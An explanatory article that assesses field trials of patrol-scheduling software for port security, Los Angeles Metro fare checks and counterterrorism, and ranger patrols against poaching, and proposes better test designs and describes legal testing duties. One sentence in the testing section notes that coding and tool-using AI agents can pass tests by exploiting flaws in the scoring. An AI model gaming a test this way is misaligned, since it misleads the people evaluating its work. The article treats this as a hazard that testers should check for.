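The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers to assess the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team judged the patrols before and after PROTECT and found that deterrence had improved, though An and colleagues give no figures. The same team had taught boat crews how to patrol better, so it was partly judging its own work. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the new schedule from that of the training.

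After PROTECT began, crews reported some illegal activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. An and colleagues count this as a success, and it may be one, but the Coast Guard could also have counted a fall in reports as a success by attributing it to deterrence.

### Fare checks on the Blue Line

The 21-day trial on the Los Angeles Metro also measured how patrols performed against real offenders. Officers followed either the game's schedules or random ones. Delle Fave and colleagues counted every warning, citation and arrest as a capture and reported averages per 30 minutes of patrol. The last row of the table is calculated from those averages.

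| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game's schedules | Random schedules, adjusted by officers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 | +59% |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 | +63% |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 | +61% |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 | +64% |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 | +2% |

Officers made changes to the random schedules that improved their results somewhat, but the game's schedules still produced more captures, and the difference was statistically significant. The test probably overstates the certainty, since it treats each half hour as independent when several came from the same patrol, but the difference is large.

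Officers caught evaders at almost the same rate per passenger checked under both kinds of schedule. The game's schedules did better because they put officers on busier trains and at busier stations, where they could check more people. A simple rule that sends officers wherever the crowds are might have done as well. Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test such a rule, but they argue that riders would eventually learn where to expect the officers.

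The trial was too short to test that argument. One patrol of at most two hours a day for 21 days gave commuters little chance to learn the odds of an inspection, as the researchers acknowledge. The results therefore do not show how riders respond to a schedule once they know it, which is the part of the model that needs game theory. TRUSTS, the earlier fare program, maximised revenue to deter evasion, but the researchers measured captures in this trial, and it is unknown whether more riders bought tickets.

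### A counterterrorism exercise with 80 officers

The Sheriff's Department also compared the program's schedule with one made by its own planners. In a one-day exercise, 80 officers in 14 teams guarded ten stations on one line. They followed the planners' schedule from 9 am to noon and the program's from 1 pm to 4 pm, with the same total patrol time in each. Security experts at each station didn't know which schedule was in use. Every half hour, they rated how much they agreed with 11 statements about the station's security, on a scale from 0 to 6.

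The program's schedule got higher average ratings on all 11 statements, but only four of the differences were statistically significant. (Delle Fave and colleagues' shorter account has 12 statements, with the program behind on one of them.)

Both schedules had 24 visits by single teams and six joint visits, so the amount of activity doesn't explain why the program's schedule did better. The program sent the most heavily armed teams to the most important stations, which the planners had not done. It also assigned each team a level of the station to patrol. The planners had left that choice to the teams, who ended up patrolling the same levels. The planners' schedule had taken a full day to prepare.

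The program's schedule was tested second, so the officers had already practised for three hours and the stations may have been busier or quieter. The experts rated the patrols they could see, and nobody tried to get past the patrols. The exercise is reasonable evidence that the program can coordinate many teams at least as well as people can, but much weaker evidence about whether the stations would have been harder to attack.

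In a test of the crime patrols, two teams patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days, issued five citations and made two arrests. The test showed that officers could follow the schedules, but it had no comparison.

### Ranger patrols in Uganda and Cambodia

Wildlife programs have had the most field tests, because poachers leave enough evidence to count. Kar and colleagues first tested the INTERCEPT model in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. They chose two areas of about nine square kilometres each where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely gone. In one month, rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity there, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 since 2003. The signs included a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares.

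Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, the comparison is 6 against 2.08. The historical average was low partly because rangers seldom went there, so a month of concentrated patrols would probably have found more than usual even if the forecast was useless. The test had no control group to rule this out.

*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports an eight-month test in the same park that did compare areas. Rangers visited 27 areas and found ten times as many snares per kilometre in those the model had predicted to be high-threat as in those it had predicted to be low-threat. Xu and colleagues later noted that only 9% of the areas were high-risk, so a few areas may account for the result.

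Xu and colleagues then ran tests with three risk groups in Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. They chose places that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating what the rangers already knew. They didn't tell the rangers which group a place was in. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre squares where rangers found poaching.

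| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The groups ranked in the predicted order in every trial. The differences in the first trial could easily be due to chance, but they are statistically significant for the two Murchison Falls trials combined and for each of the Srepok trials.

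The Murchison Falls result depends on the measure used. Rangers there walked 269 km in the high-risk places, 115 km in the medium-risk ones and 58 km in the low-risk ones. For every 100 km walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares, so the medium-risk group ranks first on this measure. The table is biased towards the high-risk group because a longer search of a square is more likely to turn up a snare, while the per-kilometre figures are biased against it because further finds in the same square are not counted. In Srepok, rangers covered similar distances in each group, and the high-risk places rank clearly first on both measures.

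The significance tests also treat each square as independent evidence. The 118 squares in the first Srepok trial came from 15 blocks, five in each risk group. Poaching tends to cluster, so these squares provide weaker evidence than 118 independent ones would.

Rangers in Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. Removing them probably spared many animals, but the increase doesn't measure how much the model helped. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016, and snares can build up for years in places that nobody checks.

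The trials are good evidence that the forecasts can distinguish places with a lot of detectable poaching from places with little. They did not test the patrol routes that PAWS can plan, because the researchers picked the places from the risk map. They also did not compare the model with the rangers' judgement. In Murchison Falls, rangers spent more time in the high-risk places without knowing the ratings, so they may already have known much of what the model predicted.

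Kong and colleagues planned their pilots of the newer WILDFLOW model, in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria, to avoid unequal patrol effort. Rangers won't see the risk ratings, and effort will be similar in all three risk groups. The researchers decided in advance to measure snares found per kilometre and whether the higher-risk groups yield more finds. They don't appear to have published results as of December 2026.

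### When more captures are bad news

Even a well-run test can mislead if it counts only what patrols find. In October 2017, rangers in a Chinese reserve tried two routes through areas where a model predicted poaching, and they found 22 snares in two days. In 34 more patrols over the next four months, they found seven more, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018).

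The rangers attributed the drop mainly to China's tougher policy on poaching that year. They may be right, but the first patrols might also have removed most of the snares, the poachers might have moved elsewhere, or the model might have been wrong about the later routes. Without comparison patrols, the counts fit all of these explanations.

The number of finds depends on how many offences there are and what share of them the patrols detect. The table uses made-up numbers for a park.

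| Situation | Snares set | Share found | Snares found | Snares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patrols | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Better searching | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Better searching, and poachers deterred | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Original patrols, but more poaching | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of finds, but the fourth leaves far more snares in the ground. A manager who ranked the rows by finds alone would put the third last, although it is by far the best for the animals.

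Three weeks on the Blue Line was probably too short for deterrence to change the number of captures much, so the extra captures suggest that officers went to more productive places. Over a year, officers following an effective schedule should catch fewer evaders per hundred passengers, so the same measure would start to make the schedule look worse.

An agency can separate these cases with a measure that doesn't come from the patrols it is judging. The trial of fish inspections in Chile used people posing as shoppers, and the one on drunk driving in Rajasthan used accident records. A transit agency could send a separate team to check tickets on a random sample of trains, chosen the same way throughout the trial. A park could have a second team search the same plots each season with the same effort.

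### How to run a better test

Staff can do some testing before any patrol goes out. They should look at the schedules the program produces in extreme conditions, such as a single patrol, a patrol for every target, or one target's value multiplied by ten. They should also search for pairs of schedules where the program gives the higher score to the one they think is worse. In TRUSTS, this search could have uncovered the plan that raises slightly more revenue while every rider evades the fare.

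Inspection is an effective way to check patrol software because the solver can choose only among the patrols on its list. It may choose a poor one if the payoffs are wrong, but it can't rewrite the payoffs or tamper with the test. AI agents that write code and use tools can pass a test in ways its designers never intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so testers have to check how such an agent got its score as well as the score itself.

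For counterterrorism, independent mock attackers are probably the best test available. Live exercises are expensive, and some guards have to know about them so that nobody gets hurt. A planning exercise is cheaper and safer. The agency could give several teams unlabeled surveillance records that an outsider could have gathered under the old and new schedules, and ask each team for its best attack. The teams should have no part in training the patrols. Experts who didn't supply the program's payoffs would estimate the damage. If the teams kept choosing targets rated as unattractive in the program, the agency would have reason to doubt the payoffs.

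Where offences are common, the agency can randomise which places or periods use the program and which use an alternative. The alternative should be a strong one, such as a rule that sends officers to the busiest trains or a map drawn by experienced rangers, and both methods should get the same patrol hours. Periods should last weeks rather than days, so that offenders have time to notice the change, and the analysis should leave out the first part of each period. The agency also needs enough comparisons to make a lucky result unlikely. If the two methods are equally good, the program has a one in four chance of doing better in two comparisons out of two, but only a one in 64 chance of doing better in six out of six.

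Before the trial starts, the agency should write down its main measure and which results would count as failure. Otherwise it can interpret an increase in reports as vigilance, as in Boston, and a drop in finds as deterrence, as rangers did in China.

A field test should also record what the program predicts. The fare model, for instance, predicts how many riders will buy a ticket at each inspection rate. If most riders pay when the model predicted that nearly everyone would evade, as seems to have happened on the Red Line in 2012, the model is wrong about riders even if its schedule beats a random one.

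### Legal duties to test

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must test them before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act's list of high-risk police uses covers software that assesses people, for example by estimating someone's risk of reoffending, but not software that only chooses where to patrol. The testing duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

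An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. The air marshal service and the Coast Guard would have to decide whether a scheduling program counts as high-impact. The memo doesn't apply to city police or county sheriffs, so it wouldn't cover a program like ARMOR or the fare patrols on the Metro.
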